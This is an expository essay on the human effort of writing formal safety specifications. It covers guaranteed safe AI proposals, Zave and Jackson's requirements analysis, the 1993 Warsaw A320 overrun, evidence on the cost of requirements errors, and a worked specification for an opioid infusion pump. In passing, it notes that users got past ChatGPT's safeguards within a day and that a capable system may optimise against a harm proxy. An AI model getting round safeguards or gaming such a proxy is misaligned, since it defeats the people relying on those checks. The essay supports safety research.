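# The human cost of specifying safety: eliciting formal safety properties from experts and stakeholders

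## What is a safety specification, and what must people decide?

A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviours or effects of a system are acceptable. Engineers write one when they want to prove that a system is safe instead of inferring it from tests, which is routine in some fields, such as robot controllers and medical-device software. The content has to come from two groups of people. Domain experts, such as pilots or grid operators, supply facts about how the system or its surroundings behave. Stakeholders, who bear the harm, the cost or the responsibility, decide what they will accept. Elicitation is the process of getting this information from both groups, and formalisation is translating it into a language with exact mathematical meaning. Both take time, and mistakes in either can go unnoticed.

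Safety specifications used to interest mainly software engineers. They now matter to AI safety as well, because supporters of a family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI want developers to prove properties of powerful AI systems before anyone relies on those systems.

### What a proof establishes

The proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification, given the world model. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires the system to refuse any sequence that could help someone make a pathogen, and the world model relates molecular structure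 to disease.

Unlike testing, a proof of this kind covers every case the model allows, including those no tester would have thought of. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day.

A safety proof holds only "given the world model", and small chances of error in that model compound over time. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a proof justifies a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the real system will meet the specification. If each step lasts an hour and ε is one in ten thousand, this lower bound falls to about 42 per cent after a year (8,760 steps), even if the proof contains no mistake. The true probability may well be higher, but the proof alone does not support a higher figure. The calculation also assumes that the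 specification is right, which a proof can't establish, since a system can be correctly proven to meet the wrong specification.

Some safety specifications are much harder to get right than others. "Nobody can log in without the correct credentials" is easy to formalise. "The chatbot never gives harmful advice" is hard to formalise because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases. Engineers can pick a measurable substitute for harm, but a substitute that tracks harm well in ordinary use may stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against it. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that almost every approach to AI safety needs some formal statement of what the system should aim at, so the difficulty is not unique to their approach. That seems fair, but it does not make the specification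 any easier to write.

### Requirement, specification and assumption

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who worked on formal methods for software, gave the standard analysis of this difficulty in a 1997 paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". They started from the idea that what people want from a machine concerns the world around it. Zave writes that the environment "is the only thing" when it comes to requirements.

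A requirement is what people want to be true in the world, usually stated in ordinary language: when someone presses the button, the lift comes to that floor. The lift's computer cannot act on this directly. It can switch a motor on and off, and it receives signals from a sensor at each floor. A specification restricts itself to such things, the events and states that the machine shares with its surroundings. Domain assumptions fill the gap between the two. They are statements about the surroundings that engineers take to hold whatever the machine does. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, gives an example for the lift: if the motor goes off while the car is rising, the car stops after another 8 inches. The three fit together in one line:

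E, S ⊢ R

E stands for the assumptions about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that what is on its right follows from what is on its left, with no further knowledge of the environment. So every fact the argument depends on has to appear in E, where somebody can question it.

The line between R and E also determines whom an engineer needs to ask. Stakeholders decide R, because people can negotiate over a requirement, weaken it or swap it for another. E covers facts that negotiation can't change, such as where a lift car comes to rest, so it has to come from domain experts. An engineer who asks only one of the two groups will end up guessing either R or E.

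*From Worlds to Machines*, by the requirements researcher Axel van Lamsweerde, describes a car that is meant to release its handbrake when the driver wants to set off. No sensor can detect that intention, so the engineers assume that rising engine speed indicates it. But on a hot day the air conditioner also raises the engine speed, which releases the handbrake even though the driver doesn't intend to move.

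### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two people died. Reverse thrust slows a plane by directing the engines' thrust forwards. The plane's designers had to make the computer block it in flight, where it is catastrophic, but allow it immediately on the runway. No sensor directly detects whether a plane is "on the runway", so the designers needed a measurable substitute.

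In the version of the case that software engineers usually teach, the stand-in was turning wheels. Set out in Zave and Jackson's terms, it looks like this:

| Term | Statement | At Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement (R) | Reverse thrust is available exactly when the plane is moving on the runway | Failed |
| Specification (S) | The computer allows reverse thrust exactly when the sensors report turning wheels | Held |
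| Assumption (E) | The sensors report turning wheels exactly when the wheels turn | Held |
| Assumption (E) | The wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving on the runway | Failed |

The problem is in the last row. On a flooded runway, a tyre can ride on a film of water without turning, which pilots call aquaplaning. O'Reilly's *Reliability requirements*, a section of the textbook *Software Engineering*, reports that the inquiry found no errors in the control system, which had operated according to its specification.

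Van Lamsweerde writes only that the accident "might have resulted" from the false assumption about wheels. This caution is justified because the actual logic was more complicated. The spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to destroy lift, could deploy only if there was weight on both main landing-gear legs or if wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. Reverse thrust required weight on both legs, regardless of wheel speed. The pilot, leaning the plane into a crosswind, touched down on the right leg 770 metres along the runway. The left leg took the plane's weight nine seconds later, with 1,275 metres of runway left, and the wheel brakes began to work about four seconds after that. The crew could not override the lock-out. They had also come in fast, with a tailwind well above the permitted limit, and the official finding put their decisions first among the causes.

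So the assumption that contributed most to the failure was probably something like "a plane that has landed has weight on both legs", rather than anything about wheels. Either way, S held, part of E was false, and R failed. More proofs about the software would not have helped, because they would all have assumed the same E.

### Reading a formula

Jackson argues that a specification fit for programmers must come down to statements of two forms. One forbids an event whenever some condition holds, as with reverse thrust in the air. The other reads "whenever c is true cause e to occur within time t". Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, has a compact way of writing the second form. For the braking system, with a limit of two seconds picked purely for illustration, it would be:

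`G (down → F[0,2] brake)`

`G` means "always", `down` means "the plane is on the runway", and the arrow means "if so, then". `F` means "at some moment", and the bracket after it limits that moment to between now and two seconds from now. `brake` means "the braking devices are working". The whole line means that whenever the plane is on the runway, the braking devices will be working at some moment within the next two seconds.

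The symbols take a few minutes to learn, but defining `down` is hard. Suppose an engineer defines it as "there is weight on both legs". Under that definition, `down` was false during the nine seconds at Warsaw. In logic, an if-then statement with a false condition counts as true, so the plane satisfied the formula for those nine seconds while it used up the runway.

Jackson's remedy is to build formulas only from terms that people can recognise reliably in the world, and to write down in plain language what each one refers to. It is clear which key a typist has hit, but much less clear whether one car has "hit" another in a traffic incident. Even "flight" causes trouble in an airline's software, since it is not obvious whether a cancelled flight counts as one.

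Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification matches what people intended. A machine can do verification because it compares one formal object with another. Validation compares a formal object with people's wishes or with physical conditions, such as a wet runway. No proof can establish that match, so a person has to judge it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda for vehicles and drones that contain AI, likewise argues that AI models may draft specifications and point out missing assumptions, but that engineers should not treat them as trusted authorities on whether a specification is valid.

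### What only people can decide

Behind even the two-second formula lie at least five decisions that neither logic nor measurement can make.

The designers had to decide which harms count. Overrunning the runway and reversing the engines in mid-air are both disasters, and a rule that makes one less likely tends to make the other more likely. An expert can estimate both rates, but deciding how many overruns to accept to avoid one in-flight reversal is a value judgment.

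People must then set the acceptable-harm boundary, which is the agreed limit, often a probability or a rate, beyond which they will not tolerate harm. Dalrymple and colleagues propose that society set it as a permitted yearly frequency for accidents of each size, ideally through collective deliberation. The period matters as much as the number. One failure in ten million landings sounds remote, but a fleet making a million landings a year should expect one every decade.

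The fourth decision is which conditions the guarantee should assume, such as how much standing water and how strong a crosswind. The guarantee doesn't hold outside the range engineers choose, but widening that range makes the proof harder or the system more conservative. The last decision is who accepts the remaining risk, and on whose behalf. The passengers at Warsaw had no say in the braking logic. Dalrymple and colleagues consider it a strength of their approach that developers must state their assumptions, because regulators and the public can then dispute them.

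A more general formula requires further choices. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, runs a programme to develop mathematical guarantees for AI. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, describes specifications that cap the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. To use such a cap, people must first agree on what "doing nothing" would be, which is far from clear for a system that somebody has to operate either way. Ammann treats the legitimacy of these choices to the people they affect as an open research problem.

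Writing a safety specification takes working hours from the experts, the stakeholders and the engineers who question them. It also takes calendar time, because a committee may put in only a few dozen hours and still need years to agree. Even then, some wrong assumptions and badly drawn limits remain in the finished specification. Reducing the hours, the delay or the errors often increases one of the others. For example, a single engineer can define `down` in an afternoon, but that definition may contain more errors.

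### Why cheaper proofs raise the share

Until recently, the proof took most of the effort in formal verification, but that effort is falling fast. In August 2026, a small team at Anthropic, an AI company, used its model Claude to work on a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the result rests on 29,511 proved theorems. In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced machine-checkable proofs for more than a hundred open-source software libraries.

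Fermat's theorem also needed almost no specification work. Its statement fits on one line, and mathematicians had agreed on what it meant for more than three centuries. Safety properties have no such agreed statement to start from. If a project spends 20 hours agreeing on a specification and 100 hours proving it, the specification takes a sixth of the effort. If proving becomes ten times faster, the specification takes two thirds of the effort, even though it still takes 20 hours.

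Trust shifts in the same direction. As proof search scales up, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The trust base is whatever people must take on trust because nothing checks it. A short, well-understood program can check a proof of any length, so nobody needs to trust whoever or whatever wrote it, but no such program exists to check whether `down` means what the pilots think it means. Ammann is making a structural argument on behalf of a funder explaining its programme, and doesn't estimate how many errors specifications contain or what consequences they have.

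Dalrymple and colleagues expect developers to reuse good specifications, so that each new AI system takes less work to verify than the last. That should work where the surroundings stay the same. When developers apply a specification to a new aircraft or a wetter airport, someone who knows the new setting needs to check its assumptions again.

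## Do specification errors dominate the cost of defects?

People who want developers to spend more on specifications often borrow from ordinary software engineering the claim that specification errors dominate the cost of defects. This can mean that these errors are the most numerous, that they do the most harm, or that they cost the most to fix. A misspelt error message and a missing rule for flooded runways each count as one defect, so the number of defects is a poor measure of harm. An error that does terrible harm may also take only ten minutes to correct. The evidence is strongest for harm, mixed for number and weak for the cost of fixing.

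In most of the research, "requirements errors" is a loose term that covers requirements that are wrong or missing, specifications that don't match them, and often false assumptions about the environment. In the terms of the Warsaw example, a study can count mistakes in R, S and E together.

### Counting requirements errors

Two widely circulated estimates put the share of defects that come from requirements at 41 per cent and 56 per cent. Both appear in *Calculating Your Return on Investment from More Effective Requirements Management* (Leffingwell, 1996), a vendor's paper that calculates how quickly a customer would recoup the price of a requirements tool and the accompanying training.

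Leffingwell takes the 41 per cent from *Reliability Measurement* (Sheldon, Kavi and colleagues, 1992), an article mainly about estimating how often software will fail. To illustrate how a team might classify defects, the article includes a pie chart of those from a single US Air Force project. It describes the large category as problems in "requirements translation", which could include a sound requirement that a developer turned into the wrong design. Nobody offered the figure as typical of software in general.

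The 56 per cent figure is even more poorly sourced. Leffingwell credits a 1984 paper by Tavolato and Vincena, who were quoting the consultant Tom DeMarco. Bender (2003), in *Improving Requirements Through Testing*, credits the same number to James Martin, another writer on software methods, and adds that 27 per cent of bugs come from design, 7 per cent from code and 10 per cent from elsewhere. Tockey (2016), in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, repeats this breakdown on a mailing list for safety engineers, citing a 2003 magazine article by Gary Mogyorodi. None of these attributions includes the name of a project or a count of bugs. Laurent Bossavit devotes a chapter to the number, with a section titled "Sample size of one", in *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, a book on how folklore in the field comes to be accepted as fact.

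Other counts vary even more. *Software Requirements and the Ethics of Software Engineering* (Jones, 2021) puts requirements errors at about 20 per cent of all software defects. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) found a similar share in testers' reports on the Mars Exploration Rovers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Of 218 reports that led to a change in the flight software, 46 (21 per cent) involved a missing or incomplete requirement. At the other extreme, *Distribution of Requirements Defects* (Berry, 2021) examined one company's list of 66 defects from traditional plan-first projects and traced 61 (92 per cent) to missing requirements.

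Part of the spread comes from what people count. One widely used set of rules counts a typing mistake as a defect if a reviewer finds it, but not if the writer notices it before the review. "Missing requirement" is also a loose category, because after the event an engineer can describe almost any unwanted behaviour as something the requirements should have ruled out.

Even with perfect counting, there would be no reason to expect requirements errors to make up the same share of defects in every project. Derek Jones made this point on the same mailing list, as quoted by Bennett (2016) in *Data on Proof effectiveness from real projects*, noting that one project may have 70 per cent of its defects in requirements and another 30 per cent. The share also changes when the number of other defects changes. Suppose a team makes 40 requirements errors and 60 others. If better programming tools halve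 the others, the requirements share rises from 40 to 57 per cent, even though the team makes as many requirements errors as before. That rise is roughly the gap between the two famous figures.

*Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime* analyses 588 requirements defects that engineers reported in an automotive project at Bosch over four and a half years. Incorrect or incomplete requirements made up 61 per cent of the defects, and incompleteness and inconsistency were the most expensive to fix. A missing requirement gives a reviewer nothing to look at, which may be why incompleteness comes up so often in this literature. Reviewers of formal specifications face the same problem.

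### Which errors do the harm

The best-known study of harm is Lutz (1993), *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*. Lutz examined 387 software errors that engineers found while integrating and testing two spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Of these, 209 (54 per cent) counted as safety-related, meaning their effects could have been significant or catastrophic; 87 were on Voyager and 122 on Galileo. For each error, Lutz asked what was wrong in the program, what human mistake led to it, and what weakness in the way people worked made the mistake likely.

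In about half of the safety-related faults (52 per cent on Voyager, 47 per cent on Galileo), the software performed a function wrongly. Others were wrong limit values or omitted operations, such as a check that incoming data made sense. The main human mistake behind all of these was a failure to recognise or understand the requirements, and in nearly half of such cases a requirement was missing altogether. Faults at the interfaces between components, by contrast, came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers.

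Lutz also found that safety-related errors tended to originate in inadequate requirements, while the other errors more often originated in design. This comparison is more informative than a percentage alone because both groups came from the same projects and testers, so many selection effects apply to them equally. But it covers only two spacecraft from one laboratory, launched in 1977 and 1989. The testers also caught all of these errors on the ground, so "harm" here is an engineer's judgement of what might have happened. And system testing is the stage at which requirements and interface problems show up, since programmers have usually removed many simple coding mistakes by then.

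Ten years later Lutz looked at what went wrong after launch. Lutz and Mikulski, in *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, studied 189 reports of the highest criticality from seven spacecraft in flight. In 145 cases the teams responded by changing procedures, ground software or documents. The other 44 led to changes in the flight software:

| Change to the flight software | Reports |
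|---|---|
| Code only | 15 |
| New requirement | 11 |
| Design logic | 9 |
| Other or unclassified | 9 |

Requirements accounted for a quarter of the critical software changes, a smaller share than code. All eleven of these changes added a requirement rather than correcting an existing one. Seven dealt with rare events, such as a cloud of debris that temporarily left a spacecraft unable to work out its position. The other four made up for failing or limited hardware, such as a damaged solar panel that could not deploy as planned.

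In Zave and Jackson's terms, many of these look like failures of E. The software met its specification, but the specification did not describe the surroundings in which the software ran. Lutz and Mikulski doubted that better requirements work could easily have prevented these failures, because the understanding needed to foresee them was difficult and expensive to gain. Some dangerous gaps would therefore probably remain even after many more hours of interviews with experts.

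Evidence from ordinary industry comes from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for workplace safety. It analysed 34 incidents involving control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the breakdown by primary cause, and the percentages convert back into whole incidents:

| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
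| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Here specification leads by a wide margin, and these were real incidents, unlike Lutz's errors of 1993. But it was the primary cause in only fifteen of 34 incidents, so even if they had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 29 and 61 per cent. They were not a random sample. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) is an awareness-raising booklet that uses case studies in which straightforward precautions would have prevented the failure. An editor choosing cases for that purpose may well favour specification mistakes, which are easy to explain in hindsight. HSE also notes that the incident analysis has not changed since the first edition of 1995, so the incidents are more than thirty years old.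 Assigning one primary cause to each incident also takes judgement, as the competing accounts of the Warsaw landing show.

Together, these studies make it likely that specification errors cause a disproportionate share of serious harm in systems that control physical equipment, but they don't establish that such errors cause most of it.

### The price of a late fix

The idea that a defect costs far more to fix the longer it stays unnoticed goes back to Barry Boehm, who worked on software costs at the aerospace company TRW. Boehm reported it in 1976 and plotted it in a 1981 book, *Software Engineering Economics*, with data from IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. In the plot, the cost of a fix rises about a hundredfold for large projects before the software reaches the customer, but much less for small ones. In 2001 Boehm and Victor Basili offered a rule of thumb that a fix after delivery often costs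 100 times as much as one made during requirements and design, though the ratio is closer to 5 to 1 for small, non-critical systems.

Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve*, call this the delayed issue effect. Nearly all the citations they traced led back to Boehm. They found nine sources that drew on real projects, including Boehm's original four, but the underlying data for many of these were no longer available. They also examined a table in a NASA paper that listed nine earlier "studies" of the effect. Only one of them, Boehm's book, rested on real project data, and four were fictitious examples.

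A popular chart credited to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute" has even less evidence to support it. According to Slashdot's *Everyone Cites That 'Bugs Are 100x More Expensive To Fix in Production'* (2021), Bossavit found that the institute was an internal training programme and that any original data date from 1981 at the latest. Olwen Morgan (2018), in *Bossavit's Leprechauns book*, objects to drawing too much from such findings, because a claim with poor evidence is unproven but not necessarily false. Morgan is right, and the claim still needs to be tested.

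Some older data already pointed the other way. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. In a million-line missile-defence system, the cost rose only slowly through coding and testing. Even Sheldon and colleagues, whose chart supplied the 41 per cent, write that the cost of correcting a defect generally stays constant during testing, but is higher once the software is in use. They say the cost of finding the next defect does rise steeply, because fewer remain.

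Menzies and colleagues tested the effect on 171 projects that ran between 2006 and 2014 and used the Team Software Process (TSP), a planning and record-keeping method. Developers using TSP log their working time in minutes, subtracting interruptions, and record when each defect was introduced and removed. The researchers divided the time a team spent on each review, inspection or test by the number of defects found there, so the figure includes the time spent finding a defect, correcting it and checking the correction. They then grouped defects by phase of origin and tested whether those removed later took longer.

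A requirements error that a reviewer found in the requirements themselves took a median of 13 minutes. The times for later discovery, with coding errors for comparison, were:

| Phase of removal | Requirements errors, median (minutes) | Requirements errors, 90th percentile | Coding errors, median | Coding errors, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 | 10 | 32 |
| Unit test | 10 | 40 | 12 | 45 |
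| Integration test | 33 | 95 | 14 | 58 |
| System test | 24 | 126 | 13 | 47 |

None of the differences in fix time between phases was statistically significant for requirements errors. The only significant difference in the whole study was that errors made in planning took three times as long to fix in unit tests as in a requirements review. The method of dividing up the time even tends to exaggerate how long late fixes take, since it spreads the overhead of running large test suites over a few defects.

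This is good evidence against a fiftyfold or hundredfold rise before delivery in projects of this kind, but it doesn't exclude a smaller one. In system tests, the slowest tenth of requirements errors took more than two hours each to fix, compared with 42 minutes in a requirements review, and slow cases like these add disproportionately to the total fix time. Fix times also varied so much that a real doubling would have been hard to detect.

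The larger limit is that these teams used TSP, which is designed to catch mistakes early, and 44 per cent of the defects were removed before coding began. Working this way may have prevented the situation in which late fixes become expensive. The projects were also small, with medians of six people, 61 days and about 4,200 lines of code. The researchers show only combinations with at least 30 cases, and these don't include requirements errors that lasted until acceptance testing, when users try the system. None of the data come from after delivery, the stage to which Boehm and Basili's 100 to 1 ratio applies.

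Menzies and colleagues answer that earlier studies reported steep rises well before delivery, so the effect should have been visible. They disclose that two of the four authors worked for the institute that developed TSP. They conclude that the effect can't be assumed to hold everywhere, but that it may persist in very large or high-assurance systems, for which they have no evidence either way.

Hillel Wayne, who teaches formal methods and so has a professional interest in the answer being yes, reviewed the research in *I \*\*\*\*ing hate Science* (Computer Things, 2021). Wayne raised the same objection about TSP and noted that three of the better papers used three different definitions of a defect. Wayne tentatively concluded that bugs found late do cost more, but indirectly, because the bugs that take longest to fix tend to be things like unexpected interactions between features, which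 are easier to catch in requirements and models than in code. On that view, the kind of mistake affects the cost at least as much as the delay does.

### From a share of defects to a share of cost

Suppose a project has 100 defects, 40 of them in requirements, and each of the other 60 costs one unit to fix. If a requirements defect costs *m* units on average, the requirements share of the total cost is 40*m* / (40*m* + 60). The table also shows this calculation for Capers Jones's figure of 20 per cent and for the 56 per cent figure, whose source is untraceable.

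| Requirements defects per 100 | Share of cost at *m* = 1 | *m* = 5 | *m* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 56% | 96% |
| 40 | 40% | 77% | 98.5% |
| 56 | 56% | 86% | 99% |

The multiplier matters far more than the number of requirements errors. At *m* = 100, anyone can conclude that these errors dominate the cost of defects without knowing how many there are. Leffingwell reasons this way, inferring from "their large number, and the multiplying effect" that requirements errors consume 70 to 85 per cent of all rework costs, but cites no measurement of that share.

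But Boehm and Basili's ratio of 100 compares a late fix with an early one, while *m* compares requirements defects with other defects, so 100 should not be used as the value of *m*. Coding errors can also reach the customer. If 10 per cent of both kinds escape and cost 100 units each, and the rest cost 1 unit each, the average cost is 10.9 units for both kinds. *m* is then 1, and the requirements share returns to 40 per cent.

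Requirements errors account for most of the cost only if they escape more often than other errors or cost more once they escape. If 20 per cent of requirements errors escape and 5 per cent of the others do, the average costs are 20.8 and 5.95 units, *m* is about 3.5, and the requirements share is 70 per cent. These escape rates are only a guess, though they seem reasonable for a system whose developers test the code hard and rarely question the requirements.

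The TSP data allow a rough check because they include requirements and coding errors removed in the same phase. The median requirements error took 0.8 times as long to remove as the median coding error in unit tests, and 2.4 times as long in integration tests. If 40 in 100 defects are requirements defects, they account for between about 36 and 61 per cent of the cost. Medians are a crude basis for a total, and the limits of the sample apply here too. Still, this is the only estimate of *m* here based on logged working time, and it does not settle whether requirements defects account for even half of the cost.

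### When the proof is right and the property is wrong

Formal verification raises the share of defects that are specification errors. If a proof eliminates all 60 of the other defects but none of the 40 specification errors, specification errors make up 100 per cent of what remains, even though the system has far fewer defects. Specification errors therefore dominate in a verified system almost by definition, so their share is a poor guide for deciding how much to spend on elicitation. The useful figures are the number of specification errors that remain and the harm each could do.

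The evidence on harm applies to formal specification better than the other evidence does, because a proof would not remove the errors it describes. Capers Jones gives the example of the millennium bug, which he says began as an explicit requirement to store years as two digits, not as a coding mistake. A program that stored years this way met its specification, and a proof would have confirmed that it did. Jones uses the case to attack the old definition of quality as "conformance to requirements".

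Proof could even make some specification errors harder to find if developers test less because of it. Testing checks a system against its written requirements, but it also lets people notice when the system behaves in ways they didn't expect. In *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski counted 65 reports, out of 326 from tests of the Mars rovers, in which somebody discovered a new requirement or a misunderstanding about an existing one. In one case, a tester sent commands to a component that was switched off and expected the software to reject them. Instead, the software held the commands and carried them out when the component restarted. This was the required behaviour, so proving that the software met its requirements would not have exposed the misunderstanding. The tester's surprise alerted the team that operators might make the same mistake in flight.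 Reading the formal property is a weaker safeguard because people can misjudge what a formula means.

The old data are least useful for estimating the effort of fixing a wrong property in a verified system. Engineers have to correct the property, change the system to match and prove the result again. The new proof may take little effort, but if the correction moves the acceptable-harm boundary or adds an assumption about the surroundings, the stakeholders and domain experts have to agree on it again, and the TSP logs don't measure that work. The harm can also be much greater than the repair effort suggests. In a system that screens DNA orders, an engineer might need only an afternoon to correct a faulty rule, but the laboratory may already have shipped the DNA.

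## How is a safety property drawn out of domain experts, and when does this fail?

Engineers often begin with a requirement that nobody disputes, such as "the infusion pump must not overdose the patient", and must turn it into formulas about flow rates and time limits. The steps are much the same in most projects, and at each one engineers need answers from people who know the device, the drug or the ward.

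The pump in this example relieves pain by feeding an opioid such as morphine into a vein at a steady background rate. The patient can press a button for an extra dose, called a bolus. Too much of the drug can stop the patient's breathing. *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, a paper from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reports that infusion pumps from several manufacturers have had problems, many of which seem to come from poor design and engineering. FDA researchers and several universities responded with public reference models, which the University of Pennsylvania's *The Generic Infusion Pump (GIP)* brings together.

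Two sets of requirements for such a pump are public. The University of Minnesota's *Infusion Pump Requirements* (2012) gives most numbers as placeholders, such as "x seconds", for somebody else to fill in. Kansas State University's *Open Patient-Controlled Analgesia Infusion Pump System Requirements* (2020) fills in many of them. Manufacturers keep their requirements confidential, so the second document only simulates what experts and engineers might have agreed on. It warns that no physician has reviewed it and that nobody should build a pump for patients from it.

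### Listing losses and hazards

A loss is an outcome that stakeholders want to avoid, such as a patient's death. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss if other conditions are unfavourable, such as a pump that delivers the drug faster than the physician prescribed. Two methods for listing hazards with experts are especially common.

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) originated in the chemical industry in the 1960s. A facilitator goes through a diagram of a plant, one part at a time, with the people who design, run and maintain it. For each part, the team combines a quantity, such as flow, with a guide word from a fixed list, such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse". The team then asks what could cause that deviation, what would follow and what already protects against it. For the pump, "more flow" prompts the team to consider the overdose, and "no flow" a blocked tube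 and a patient in pain. "Reverse flow" prompts them to consider fluid moving from the patient back into the pump, which they might otherwise have missed.

HAZOP teams look for departures from the intended design, so they can miss harm that occurs while every part works as designed. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, is meant to catch such cases. The team names the losses and hazards, then draws a diagram of who controls what. Here the physician prescribes, the nurse programs the pump, the pump controls the flow, and the patient's button sends requests to the pump. For each command, the team asks whether harm could follow from not giving it, giving it, giving it too early or too late, or stopping it too soon or too late. Finally, the team looks for reasons the controller might do any of these.

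The command "deliver an extra dose" can be dangerous even when the pump works as designed. A drowsy patient normally stops pressing the button, which protects against an overdose, but a well-meaning relative may press it instead. The patient then keeps receiving a drug they did not ask for.

Neither method can prove that the list of hazards is complete. Both depend on who participates, and a large study can occupy a team for weeks.

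### Interviewing the expert

*Plenty to FRET About* (Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how English requirements for a robot that helps people get dressed were turned into formal ones. An earlier hazard analysis, which partly used a software version of HAZOP with the guide words "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "value", had led to 146 requirements in ordinary English. One expert on the robot reviewed all of them. Two researchers then translated them into a formal notation over ten weeks, and spent about ten hours discussing unclear wording with the expert.

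Their questions were about whether a sentence contained one obligation or several, exactly when the robot had to respond, and what the vague words meant. One requirement, for the robot to track the user, warn them at a boundary "and/or" provide an emergency stop, became three. "Timely" became 30 seconds in one place and five ticks of the robot's clock in another. For detecting possible collisions, "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9.

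The expert based these numbers on experience with laboratory dressing experiments. That is a reasonable basis for estimating how well a detector performs, but 0.9 also means the robot may miss one possible collision in ten. Stakeholders should decide whether the people it dresses should accept that. In an interview, a domain expert's estimate of what is achievable can easily become the limit on acceptable harm without anyone deciding that it should.

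Engineers also need to write down what the expert takes for granted. The University of Minnesota lists 19 such assumptions. One is that the physician's prescription is correct, so a pump that accurately delivers a mistaken prescription can still meet its specification. Another is that a clinician will always be available to respond to an error. A nurse on a night shift might dispute this, and if it is false, an alarm may not protect the patient. The list would also need to include the drug's concentration. The pump measures volume in millilitres, but the drug's effect depends on the dose in milligrams, so a container at twice the labelled strength doubles the dose at every permitted flow rate.

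### Turning "overdose" into a measurable quantity

Like the designers of the plane at Warsaw, the engineer has to find measurable substitutes for the expert's goals. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) did this in *Safe-ROS* for a robot that inspects nuclear sites. They turned "maintain a safe distance from obstacles" into a rule that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm. Software can follow that rule, but the rule prevents a collision only if the sensor detects the obstacle and the robot can brake within 5 cm.

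Whether a dose is an overdose depends on the patient's weight, tolerance and other drugs, but the pump can only measure flow. The table shows how the formula might grow as the expert answers five questions. The four-hour window and ten-second limit are illustrative, while the sensor error comes from Kansas State.

| Question for the expert | Possible answer | Effect on the formula |
|---|---|---|
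| What can the pump measure? | The flow of the drug | `G (rate ≤ r)` |
| Over what window does the dose matter? | Any period of four hours | Add `G (dose4 ≤ D)` |
| Do extra doses count? | Yes, and the pump must check before giving one | Add `G (bolus_starts → dose4 + b ≤ D)` |
| How wrong can the sensor be? | Up to 0.1 ml an hour | Replace `dose4` with `measured4 + 0.4` |
| What harm comes from stopping? | Pain returns and the vein may close | Add `G (measured4 ≥ T → F[0,10] rate ≤ k)` and `G (running → rate ≥ k)` |

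`G` still means "always", and `F[0,10]` means "at some moment within the next ten seconds". `dose4` is the volume the patient received in the last four hours, `D` is the maximum allowed in that time, and `b` is the volume of one extra dose. Basic temporal logic has no symbol for adding up a flow, so the engineer has to define `dose4` separately, and much of the formula's meaning depends on that definition.

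A limit on the rate alone rules out a two-second spike that may be harmless, but allows a rate just under the limit to continue all night, which can do a great deal of harm. The University of Minnesota therefore combines an absolute ceiling with a lower one that the pump may exceed for a few seconds in any period of several hours. This allowance must hold for every such period, whenever it starts. If the software reset its counter every four hours, a patient could receive the full allowance just before a reset and again just after it.

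Kansas State University gives the example of an extra 1 mg dose on request, at most once every six minutes. That allows 40 mg in four hours on top of the background flow, so an expert who considered only the background flow when choosing `D` would have chosen the wrong number. The pump also has to check the total before it starts an extra dose, because once the dose has pushed the total over the limit, the drug is already in the patient.

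The sensor question separates the requirement from the specification. The requirement is about `dose4`, the dose the patient actually received, but the software can only use `measured4`, the dose the sensor reported. An error of 0.1 ml an hour adds up to 0.4 ml over four hours, so the software must stop 0.4 ml short of the limit. This works only while the sensor stays within its tolerance. If the sensor sticks at a low reading, the pump can satisfy the formula while giving an overdose, so the expert also has to decide how the pump should detect a faulty sensor and how it should respond.

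The last question is the hardest, because stopping the pump also does harm. When the maximum dose is reached, Kansas State's pump drops to a "keep vein open" rate (`k` in the table) of 1 ml an hour. But this flow still contains the drug, and 1 ml an hour is also the pump's lowest background rate, so a patient already on that rate would lose only the extra doses.

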